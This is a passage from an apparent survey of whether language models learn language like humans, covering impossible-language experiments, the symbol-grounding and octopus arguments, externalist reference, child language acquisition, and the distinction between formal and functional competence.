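In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of the claim on Transformers. They made each impossible language by applying a fixed procedure to every sentence in the English text of the BabyLM Challenge. The examples below apply these procedures to a new sentence, "She feeds the very old dog", and count each word as one token and the full stop as another.

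| Language | Procedure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | very . She dog the feeds old |
| Fixed shuffle | One scrambled order for each sentence length | old She . the dog feeds very |
| Local shuffle | The same reordering within every short stretch, here of three tokens | the She feeds dog very old . |
| Even–odd | Every other token first, then the rest | She the old . feeds very dog |
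| Full reversal | The whole sentence backwards | . dog old very the feeds She |
| Partial reversal | Everything after a random point backwards | She feeds . dog old very the |
| Late verb marker | A singular or plural marker four words after the verb | She feed the very old dog SG . |

Each family had a control close to ordinary English. In the control for the late verb marker, the marker came right after the verb, as in "She feed SG the very old dog". The reversed languages and their control also contained an extra marker, not shown in the table, at a random point.

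The researchers trained GPT-2 small models from scratch, five for each language, and tested them throughout training on 10,000 new sentences in the same language. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the sentences better. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. A model with an average surprisal of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

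English was easiest to learn in every family, but the margins varied widely. The random shuffle was hardest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local shuffles, which were easier when they reordered shorter stretches. The reversed languages were much closer in difficulty to their control, and the languages with late verb markers were closer still.

Because those last differences were so small, the team looked at the verb markers separately. The control model was best at predicting correctly placed markers, and its predictions were affected most when one was missing. The other models also learned where the marker belongs, but less well, and they did better when the rule counted tokens than when it counted words.

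The team then traced where the models kept the subject's number. They took the internal state a model had computed for a plural subject, inserted it while the model was processing the same sentence with a singular subject, and checked whether the model now favoured the plural marker. They repeated this at each layer and each word. All the models stored the number at the subject and later moved it to the position just before the marker. The control model reached nearly perfect results after about 1,500 training steps, earlier than the others. So GPT-2 can learn a counting rule, but it learns the English-like rule faster, which is what a soft constraint would produce.

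### Criticisms and follow-ups

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. They object that a random shuffle has no structure to learn, and that a fixed shuffle is a separate random language for each sentence length, so any learner would find it hard. They give more weight to the finding that GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every impossible language was harder than English. Both descriptions are accurate, and the dispute is about whether the small differences matter.

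A toy language helps show which differences are informative. Suppose it has two equally likely sentences, "dogs bark" and "cats purr". The first word carries 1 bit of surprisal and the second carries none, because the first word determines it. Reversing the word order leaves these values unchanged, since "bark" also determines "dogs". But if the word order is random, there are four equally likely strings, and even a perfect predictor has 2 bits of surprisal per sentence.

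A random shuffle makes text less predictable for any learner, so a model's higher perplexity on shuffled text is no evidence of a bias. Bowers and Mitchell are right to set that result aside. Reversible procedures, such as the fixed shuffle, lose no information, so a perfect predictor that knew the rule would do as well on the altered text as on English. When GPT-2 does worse, the cause must lie in how it learns. But that cause could be a general preference for simple rules and short distances rather than anything specific to language.

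The comparison of verb markers has a related weakness. Tim Hunter's *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024) states the objection in its title. Constituents are the units that a structural rule refers to, such as "the girl who can swim". A learner can find the positions "right after the verb" and "four words after the verb" without recognizing any constituents. The result therefore shows that GPT-2 favours short distances, but not that it favours structural rules over linear ones, the contrast that matters most in the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

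Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, object to how Kallini and colleagues ranked their languages from less to more impossible, because no accepted theory explains what makes one language more impossible than another.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, extended the experiment to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and compared each with six altered versions. GPT-2 found the real language easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. It found the real language easier than the locally shuffled version in eight of the nine languages, but easier than the fully reversed version in only two. The result was also two when the researchers merely swapped the first and third words. All the versions of Russian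 and Italian, real and altered, were harder than any version of the other languages, so GPT-2 did not separate the possible languages from the impossible ones as a group.

This is a serious challenge to the 2024 result, although a count of wins gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. In many comparisons the two learning curves almost coincided, and swapping two words leaves most of a sentence unchanged. Ziv and colleagues also used Wikipedia text, divided it into tokens differently and chose different training settings, and they acknowledge that these choices could have changed the results. Another 2025 study, led by Xiulin Yang, had used several languages and found a preference for real ones.

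Results have varied most for reversed text. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 small had a final prediction error of 0.83 on ordinary English and 1.81 on reversed English, a far larger gap than in the other studies. But this result comes from only one training run per language, so it doesn't outweigh theirs.

All of these experiments used small models. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included much larger ones, with up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage by which perplexity was higher on an impossible language than on its control. Qwen2.5 is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

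| Language | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Late verb marker, counting words | 32.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Even–odd | 30.3% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, which lets them learn impossible languages nearly as well as possible ones. They argue that this brings the evidence closer to Chomsky's claim. But they fine-tuned the larger models, continuing to train models that already knew ordinary English. Such a model can treat an impossible language as English in code. Within the Qwen family, a 28-fold increase in size reduced the gap for the fixed shuffle only from 21.8 to 17.0 per cent, so much of the improvement over GPT-2 may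 come from earlier training or other differences between the models. The random shuffle is the exception, because a model cannot recover a random order however much it knows.

### What the mixed results imply

The claim of "equal facility" is too strong. Small models trained from scratch have more trouble learning languages that scatter related words, even when the scrambling loses no information. But the languages that give them trouble don't match the ones generative linguists consider impossible for humans. Models usually learn a reversed language, which keeps neighbouring words together, about as well as the original, although no human language works that way. The models share some human biases, most clearly one towards short distances between related words. There is no good evidence yet that they also have a bias towards structural rules strong enough to explain why human languages avoid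 linear ones.

None of this settles premise 4, because a learner might be able to learn many strange languages and still learn English from a child's input. Bowers and Mitchell see a connection between the two, because a learner open to too many languages should need more data to find the right one, and language models do need more data than children. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a model's biases can be informative even if it also learns languages that people can't.

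Kallini and Potts propose using the mismatches to build better models. Unlike people, transformers have, in effect, a perfect memory for long stretches of text. Kallini and Potts suggest that limiting this memory might make the models favour short distances more strongly, as human languages do. They also want to find out which models can handle new pairs of languages that Hunter designed to take constituents into account.

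## The view that meaning needs contact with the world and with other people

A learner could know every rule of English grammar and still not know what an otter is. Some critics of text-only models accept that text can teach a good deal of grammar but deny that it can teach meaning. Others extend the objection to grammar, arguing that children learn words and grammar together by working out what people are trying to tell them.

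### A dictionary with no way out

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up one string of characters, finds a definition made of other strings, looks those up, and finds only more characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings by guessing that the entries describe a familiar world, much as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, but a learner with no first language would have no such starting point.

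The symbol grounding problem, as Harnad called it, is how symbols can be about anything, except in the minds of the people who read them, if a system handles them only by their shapes. He proposed connecting some symbols to perception. A learner that can recognize horses and stripes could then learn the word "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". So even on Harnad's view, many words need no perceptual grounding of their own, as long as other words have it.

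Ordinary text offers far more than a dictionary because it records how people use words as well as how they define them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that patterns of use shape a model's vectors, whereas the symbols in older AI programs were usually arbitrary. But they think Harnad's problem returns in a new form, because a vector seems to connect only to other vectors.

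### The octopus test

The best-known argument against learning meaning from text comes from the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation M between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to achieve by using them:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, so M is a set of pairs. One pair might join "Open the window!" to the wish that the listener open a particular window. To understand an expression is to get from it to the intent. Bender and Koller also recognize conventional meaning, the part that stays the same whenever people use an expression. They argue that a learner can get neither kind from form alone, meaning the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. Their thought experiment runs as follows:

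1. Two English speakers, A and B, wash up on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable.
2. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to fit the conversation.
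4. A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it falls back on "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said after similar messages. A is satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply.
5. A bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful answer.

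Bender and Koller's argument goes beyond the older Chinese room argument. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions perfectly by following a rule book. Bender and Koller predict instead that a learner trained only on form would eventually give bad answers.

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which suggested, among other things, punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. When they asked it to continue "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They argued that no pure language model could do even this sum.

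That prediction was wrong. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, cites a 2023 study in which Lee and colleagues taught small Transformers to add. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that current models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Those answers are weaker evidence than the addition study, because developers train chatbots on human feedback as well as text, and models can learn to add without that feedback.

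The bear scenario is not a good test of understanding. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, object that people can fail tests like this too. Many fluent English speakers would not know how to defend themselves against a bear with two sticks. The story also doesn't prove that the octopus must fail, since a learner with enough text might have come across advice about bears.

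### Does the conclusion follow from the story or the definition?

Even if the octopus could answer every question well, Bender and Koller could still argue from their definition of meaning that it doesn't understand. Sugawara and Tsugita read them as holding that a system dealing only in forms fails to understand meaning "by definition", in which case the octopus example adds nothing to the argument.

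The definition isn't enough by itself, because it makes meaning a relation between words and something else without requiring a learner to have observed that other thing. People often work out what they can't observe from its effects. Bender and Koller therefore need a further premise, and they state that text contains too little evidence about speakers' intents for a learner to reconstruct them. The octopus story is supposed to make this premise convincing, but they mostly assume it in telling the story. They say at the outset that the octopus has learned only which words go together.

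Guerzhoy compares the octopus to early astronomers, who recorded lights moving across the sky and had to guess what produced the pattern. Many theories fitted the records, and a preference for simple ones helped narrow them down. An octopus with the same preference might consider every account of what the two islanders could be talking about and choose the simplest that explains their messages. Guerzhoy sees no clear reason why this is impossible.

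The octopus might get extra help from things it shares with the islanders, such as tides and daylight. Guerzhoy jokingly calls this "cheating" and asks whether numbers such as π could help in the same way. A learner that keeps finding 3.14159 near "circle" and "diameter" has a clue that doesn't depend on seeing anything. But mathematics is the most favourable case, because a number's relations to other numbers are nearly everything there is to know about it. An otter also has a smell and a weight, and someone has to encounter an otter to learn them.

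Bender and Koller's other thought experiment is harder to answer. In it, a model is trained on English text and, separately, on a large collection of photos, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures. A user then gives it a photo and asks how many of the dogs in it are jumping. They admit that the test is unfair, but argue that a person who knows English can do it and that the training data lack what the model would need.

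This shows that text-only training leaves something out, but it doesn't show how much. Conceptual-role theories locate meaning in the relations among concepts, so a supporter of them could reply that the model has nearly all of the meaning of "dog" and lacks only the connection to the pictures.

### What a perfect questioner could recover

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) analyzed the dispute mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They started from an objection that Bender and Koller had already discussed, that code on the internet contains assertions. Programmers write these lines, such as "assert x == 3", to check that two expressions have the same value. Ordinary text offers similar clues to meaning. "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" equates two descriptions of one animal, and people are more likely to write such a sentence when it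 is true.

The learner in their proof has something much better than text. It can ask whether two expressions, e and e′, have the same value in a context κ, and the answer is always correct:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

The double brackets stand for the value of an expression in a context. After a finite number of questions, the learner has to give each expression a representation. A second program then has to determine from the representations alone whether two expressions have the same value in a given context.

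The learner can always succeed if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it makes sense, as in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through every possible string in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value as the expression, and uses that string's position in the list as the representation. For both "2+6" and "3+5", it works through the single digits and stops at "8", so the second program can determine that the two sums are equal.

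The learner has only sorted expressions into groups with equal values, without finding out what eight is. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning requires identifying things in the world, a system without grounding can't have it in any direct sense. Such a system can still recover the relations among expressions in these languages. This result fits conceptual-role theories but doesn't solve Harnad's problem.

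The method can fail when an expression's value depends on its context, as it does for variables in code and for pronouns. Merrill and colleagues prove this with a family of short programs. Each defines an expression, leq(), that is true if a visible number n is less than a secret number M, which stays the same throughout a language and may be infinite. The learner has to represent leq() and True so that the second program can determine when they are equal.

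Suppose the learner tries n = 5, n = 100 and n = 1,000, and the two expressions are equal each time. An infinite M would explain this, but so would M = 1,001, in which case the expressions differ once n reaches 1,001. However many values the learner tries, a secret number one higher than the largest of them would give the same answers as an infinite M. So no finite set of questions is enough for every language in the family.

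The proof is correct, but it is weak evidence about English. It requires the learner to be right in infinitely many contexts and does not allow for the kind of lapses that count as performance errors in people. If n never goes above a million, about twenty questions are enough, because each one can halve the remaining possibilities. Grounding would not automatically help, because a learner that ran the programs and saw only "True" or "False" on the screen would face the same difficulty. It would need to see M itself. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect English to be harder to learn this way than code.

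### Words that refer through their history

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) defends the possibility that a speaker can use a word to refer to something without working out what the word refers to.

Mandelkern and Linzen imagine ants at a picnic leaving a trail that happens to look like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while a logic student called Luke sends a text message with the same words. The ants' trail isn't about anyone, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It is false, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. The message would still be about Peano even if Luke had never heard of him before reading one mistaken sentence that credited him with the proof. Luke's only substantial belief about "Peano" would then fit Gödel instead. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the message is still about Peano because Luke belongs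 to a community whose use of the name goes back to him.

Philosophers call this position externalism, and Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made the main arguments for it in the 1970s. Putnam observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", the remark is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when the speaker can't identify one. Ordinary speakers rely on experts to settle which trees the word covers.

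Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets could have held the same beliefs about "water" and written the same books, but the word would still have referred to a different liquid on each planet.

If the books on Earth and Twin Earth were identical, nothing in them could show a reader which liquid they were about, so Bender and Koller are right that form doesn't determine reference. But the beliefs of the people who wrote the books wouldn't determine it either, so if this counts against language models, it counts against people too.

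Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the important question is whether a language model belongs to a linguistic community, though they don't claim to have settled it. One objection is that members must draw the usual inferences, for instance from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". They reply that a model should be able to learn just such connections between words. Another objection is that a speaker must intend to refer. Luke's case shows that this can't mean intending to refer to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs, since Luke would then be referring to Gödel. A weaker requirement is that the speaker intend to use the word as others do, but it is disputed whether models have intentions at all.

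Externalism is a good reply to the claim that a word refers only if the speaker has had contact with the thing, but it also makes reference very easy to achieve. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), argue that the output of a simple program that copies long stretches of its training text can refer derivatively. When the program prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to Shakespeare because it did so in the original text. The words in a library book also refer in this way, although the book does not know English.

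Luke also knows little about Peano. A child who called every tree a beech might be referring to beeches, but a parent would still say that the child hadn't learned the word. So a model's words could refer even if its lexical knowledge were poor. This account still requires contact with the world, because somebody in the community must once have met Peano or examined a beech.

### Grounding through training

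Coelho Mollo and Millière argue for a stronger conclusion, that some of a model's internal states can be about the world whether or not anyone interprets them. They call this referential grounding. Links from a word to a mental image, to other words or to a database entry don't count, because they connect one representation to another without explaining how any of them connects to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that such links don't count but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

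Their account comes from theories of how brain states represent things, and it has two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have the function of carrying that information, because evolution, learning or training favoured it for doing so. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts kept animals alive by doing so. Similarly, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. The second condition makes error possible, since a cell that responds when there is no edge has failed to perform its function.

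The information condition is fairly easy to satisfy. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. Most people have likewise learned about enriched uranium only from what others say and write, but their remarks are still about uranium.

The condition about function is harder to meet, because training seems to favour only states that help with predicting words. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply mainly by pointing to the further training that companies give chatbots. If judges choose the more accurate of two answers, and a program then adjusts the model to make such answers more probable, the adjustment favours internal states that help the model get facts right. Those states have a function that depends on the facts and not just on the text.

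This reply is a problem for anyone who thinks that text alone is enough. The judges are people who know something about the world, and their choices supply information that the original text did not. If referential grounding comes from training on those choices, then text-only training didn't provide it. The judges can also reward only what they believe, so where they share a mistake, training favours states that match it.

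Grindrod raises a different objection in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024). Grindrod argues that models were already impressive before this relatively minor stage of training, so it would be odd if the stage determined whether they meant anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is doesn't settle whether its internal states are about anything. Some simple animals have internal states that represent things, and a complicated machine might have none.

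Their argument about text prediction alone is more tentative. It relies on Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained only to predict moves in written records of Othello games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Nanda and colleagues later found patterns in the model's internal activity that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they edited that activity to change a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match. Keeping track of the board had helped the model predict moves, so training favoured internal states that tracked it.

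The experiment shows that a model trained on strings can represent more than strings. But a list of Othello moves completely determines the position on the board, while a newspaper comes nowhere near determining the state of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case and expect models to form such representations from ordinary text only in limited areas.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that if an untrained model's random parameters happened to match a trained model's exactly, the untrained model's states would still be about nothing, because they have no history. Yet the two models would give the same answers to every question, so tests of linguistic competence can't be measuring referential grounding in this sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that such grounding doesn't amount to understanding. In a later post for the Brains Blog, they add that a model's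 representations might not match human concepts at all, in which case its states could be about the world without giving it a human speaker's word meanings.

### Learning from people who mean something

The case for interaction starts from what children do. Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions*, build on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who attributes language learning to two sets of skills. One is intention reading, which includes sharing attention, following a pointing finger and recognizing what someone is trying to communicate. The other is pattern finding, which includes distributional learning. Beuls and Van Eecke show how the two work together:

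1. A child's stuffed bear disappears from view and someone says "bear gone". The child connects the whole phrase to what just happened.
2. A ball disappears and someone says "ball gone". By comparing the two occasions, the child works out "bear", "ball" and a pattern, "X gone", for things that disappear.
3. A parent asks for the bear with "gimme bear". The child already knows "bear", so the rest must be the request, which gives a new pattern, "gimme X".

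In this account, grammar and meaning develop together. A child learns a small piece of grammar such as "X gone" by comparing events as well as sounds.

Children's guesses about what a phrase means can be wrong. Beuls and Van Eecke describe a Flemish two-year-old who heard adults say "goed weekend" ("have a good weekend") when leaving the day-care centre. At home, the toddler began to say it whenever they left the room for a few minutes to fetch a toy. The toddler had understood that the phrase was a way of saying goodbye, but not that it referred to Saturday and Sunday. Children correct such guesses as they find out which uses work.

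A text-only learner could find some of the same patterns. By counting the contexts in which words appear, it could notice that "bear gone" and "ball gone" share a word in the same position. It would not learn from these two phrases that "gone" has to do with disappearing. The example shows how interaction could help a child choose the right grammatical pattern quickly, but it doesn't show that a learner needs interaction to find the pattern.

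Bender and Koller collect several findings about real children:

- Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, as Snow and colleagues noted in 1976.
- Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker but not from television or radio, in experiments that Kuhl described in 2007.
- Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from a person who was attending to the same thing as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen, according to Baldwin in 1995.
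- Toddlers had larger vocabularies if their caregivers more often named what the child was already looking at, as Tomasello and Farrar found in 1986.

Together these findings are good evidence that young children learn better from a person who is paying attention to them. They are less informative about grammar, since Kuhl's experiments were about speech sounds and the last two findings are about words. The vocabulary finding is a correlation, and parents who name what their child is looking at may differ from other parents in many ways.

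None of the findings shows what every possible learner needs. Bender and Koller conclude that because children don't learn meaning from form alone, "we should not expect machines to do so either." That doesn't follow, because a machine can learn differently from a child. A toddler can ignore a foreign television programme, whereas a training program adjusts the model after every batch, whatever the text contains.

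Caroline Rowland and colleagues make a similar case about children in a 2025 framework of language acquisition. They describe learning as an active process driven by children's growing social, cognitive and motor skills. A baby who learns to crawl can reach new objects and so hear new words about them. On this view, what a child does affects what people say to them, so the child's input isn't a fixed body of text with pictures added.

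### What text leaves out about intentions

Beuls and Van Eecke trace four weaknesses of language models to learning from text: they make things up, reason poorly, need enormous amounts of data and reproduce the biases of their sources. Some of these weaknesses support the case for learning through interaction better than others.

The view is strongest for pragmatic inference, working out what someone implies without stating it. If a colleague mentions that the laboratory door was locked this morning, you can infer that it usually isn't, because otherwise they would have no reason to mention it. A text records the remark but often not the reason for making it. Still, novels, letters and arguments contain many explanations of why people said things, so a model has some evidence to learn from. The weak results that Beuls and Van Eecke cite date from 2024 or earlier, and models have since become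 far better at reasoning.

Bias is a poor example, since a child who grows up among prejudiced people can pick up their prejudices through normal interaction. The point about data is stronger, but Beuls and Van Eecke also call comparing word counts "virtually meaningless", because text and conversation are different kinds of input. If they are right, the gap in word counts alone can't show that children learn efficiently because they interact.

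They also report simulations in which software agents learn words only by interacting. In one, ten agents start with no words. A speaker draws a listener's attention to one of three to ten objects, each described by 20 measurements such as area and colour, and invents a word if it has none that fits. The listener picks an object, the speaker reveals whether it was the right one, and both adjust their vocabularies. After about 50,000 exchanges, the listener chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time. This shows that feedback can produce shared, grounded words without any text. But researchers had already reduced the objects to a small set of useful measurements, which made the task much easier than learning English.

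### What a text-only learner should lack

The arguments lead to different expectations about what a text-only model will be unable to do.

| Argument | What should be missing | Grammar | Word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: words must connect to things outside language | The ability to tell what a word refers to, such as which animal in a photo is the otter | Largely unaffected | Affected, most clearly for words about things people perceive |
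| Interaction: learners must work out what people intend | A sense of why people say what they say, and the ability to learn from little input | Affected, at least in how much input the learner needs | Affected |

Bender and Koller accept that models learn agreement and other parts of grammar, so high scores on minimal pairs are not evidence against their view about meaning. If a text-only model learned grammar from as much input as a child receives, that would be evidence against the claim that learning grammar requires interaction, but not against the claim that children use interaction to learn it.

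It is hard to tell from a text-only model's mistakes which argument is right, because the model lacks both senses and social interaction. A learner with a camera but nobody to talk to would be a better test. Matching pictures with words should greatly improve its knowledge of words like "otter" if reference is the main problem, but should help much less if the main problem is reading intentions, because a photo of an otter doesn't show whether the person who said "otter" was naming the animal, warning a child not to touch it or asking for the toy.

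## What counts as knowing a language, and how models are tested for it

According to the compromise view, text can teach a model the rules of a language but may not teach it everything people need to use it. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known version of this view in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. They warn against two common mistakes, assuming that a fluent system thinks well and concluding that a system that reasons badly can't be a good model of language.

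In their sense, formal competence includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" couldn't, that verbs agree with their subjects, and that "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine although "a days" isn't. Functional competence draws on abilities that people also use without language: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and working out what others think. Word meaning involves both. Knowing that a widow has lost a spouse is formal competence, while knowing how widows' pensions work is functional.

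Mahowald and colleagues judge that models had come close to human-level formal competence in English by 2023. Some of their evidence concerns patterns so rare that memorization is unlikely to explain the models' performance. In one study, researchers found only 58 sentences like "Surprising though I know it may be" among 7 billion, but models showed some sensitivity to the pattern.

### Evidence from the brain

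The distinction between the two kinds of competence comes from research on human brains. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow to infer which brain areas are active. A network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences. It doesn't respond when they do arithmetic, follow a computer program, listen to music or think about what someone else believes.

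Brain damage offers stronger evidence, because it shows what people can still do without a particular brain area. People with global aphasia lose nearly all ability to speak or understand speech, yet some can still play chess, do sums and reason about causes. People with semantic dementia show the opposite pattern. They continue to speak but lose knowledge of the world, such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when they are tested with pictures instead of words.

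Some neuroscientists dispute this view. Murphy and Woolnough think it relies too heavily on fMRI, and Forkel and Hagoort question the separation of formal and functional language use altogether (both cited in Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*).

Even if this picture is right about adults, it doesn't settle how people learn a language. Someone who loses language after a stroke at sixty has already spent decades using language and thought together. Mahowald and colleagues themselves note that children who get access to language late also learn later to reason about other people's minds. Two abilities can be separate in adults even if children need each one to acquire the other.

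### Functional failures in 2023 and since

The other half of the case is based on models' errors. GPT-4 could do arithmetic with small numbers but not with large ones. Models stated falsehoods, and one produced "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." In tests of false belief, one character moves an object while another is away, and the model has to predict where the absent character thinks it is. Some researchers reported that models had mastered these tests. Others then changed the stories slightly, for instance by having someone tell the absent character about the move, and the models' scores fell below chance.

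Several of these examples are out of date. The leading models of 2026 can do mathematics far harder than long multiplication, although they still sometimes state falsehoods. Simpler functional tasks no longer require a leading model. Hanna and colleagues found that models with only 2 to 8 billion parameters, which had not been trained to follow instructions, could name the capitals of countries and keep track of which object was in which box. The researchers left out social reasoning because models were generally poor at it.

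This progress doesn't refute the compromise view. Companies now train their leading models on much more than next-word prediction, including human feedback and problems with checkable answers. Mahowald and colleagues claimed that word prediction alone seemed insufficient, and they explicitly denied that functional competence was out of reach for models that learn from language. A model that acquired robust reasoning only by predicting text would be evidence against their claim. The smaller models provide some evidence of this kind, but their tasks were easy.

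### Whether form and use come apart

Usage-based linguists object that the division is artificial, because children learn a pattern such as "X gone" together with what people do with it. The choice between "a dog" and "the dog" illustrates the problem, since it is a basic point of English grammar but depends on what the listener already knows.

Mahowald and colleagues face the same difficulty. They class knowing how meanings combine as formal competence. Yet they report that models can recognize the pattern in "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" and still fail to infer that if the syntax improves, so do the semantics. They treat this as good form with poor functional understanding, but by their own definition it looks more like a gap in formal competence.

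Hanna and colleagues looked for the division inside models. They chose five formal tasks, including agreement and the plurals of invented words such as "trult", and five functional ones, including the boxes and the capitals. For each task in each of five models, they searched for a circuit, a small set of internal connections that could do the task while the rest of the model processed misleading input. The circuit for agreement might work from "The keys on the cabinet" while everything else worked from "The key on the cabinet". They then calculated how much of the model's ability the circuit preserved:

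F = (circuit's score − misled model's score) / (full model's score − misled model's score)

Each circuit had to reach at least 0.85. The circuits for different formal tasks shared few connections, though they should have shared many if models had something like the brain's language network. Overlap was the number of connections that two circuits shared, divided by the number found in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal task and a functional one.

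The team also ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits did better on other tasks of their own type, formal or functional, than on tasks of the other type. The models therefore had some specialisation but no single region for grammar. This doesn't settle whether they know grammar, since that knowledge could be stored in one place or in many.

### What a lapse would be in a model

A more basic objection is that "competence" is the wrong word for anything a model has. In people, removing an obstacle such as limited memory or time can reveal knowledge they already had. With a pencil and enough time, a reader can work out even "The letter that the clerk that the mayor hired lost arrived", which is good evidence that the reader already knew the grammar needed to understand it.

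*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) argues that models don't get tired or distracted, so a model that knew a rule should apply it at least as consistently as a person does. Katzir objects that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models, as quoted in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025). If so, a model has only its probabilities, and no underlying knowledge that they could distort.

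Millière suggests some possible counterparts to human lapses. In a 2018 experiment, Giulianelli and colleagues found a pattern in a recurrent network's activity that indicated whether a subject was singular or plural. When the network got agreement wrong, they shifted the pattern slightly towards the correct grammatical number, and the network did better. The mistakes therefore came partly from wrong values in a mechanism that the network used. But the researchers supplied the right answer, which is closer to prompting a speaker than to giving the speaker time to think, so the improvement doesn't show that the network already knew it.

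Competing mechanisms would be a better parallel. Nanda and colleagues followed a small Transformer as it learned modular addition, the arithmetic used with clocks. It first memorized answers, then developed a general method, and only later lost the memorized answers. While both were present, the memorized answers could in principle have interfered with the working method. Removing them would reveal the method without supplying any answers, much as giving a reader a pencil and more time reveals what the reader already knows. It is not yet known how many of large models' grammatical mistakes arise this way.

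A simpler possibility is that the test demands something besides grammar. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank in which such demands hid what models could do. This possibility is central to the dispute over how to test a model's grammar.

### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

Researchers can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, or compare the probabilities it assigns to two versions of the sentence. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

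Between November 2022 and February 2023, Dentella and colleagues tested three OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT. They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight points of grammar such as agreement, nested clauses and the order of adverbs. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for every sentence. Eighty native speakers each judged the ten sentences for one point of grammar, also ten times per sentence.

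The models were right 57.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They answered "yes" 74.7 per cent of the time, and none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Text-davinci-003 had the strongest bias towards "yes". Its totals imply that it accepted about 95 per cent of the grammatical sentences and 84 per cent of the ungrammatical ones. The models were also inconsistent, and on average nearly two of a model's ten answers to the same sentence differed from its most common answer.

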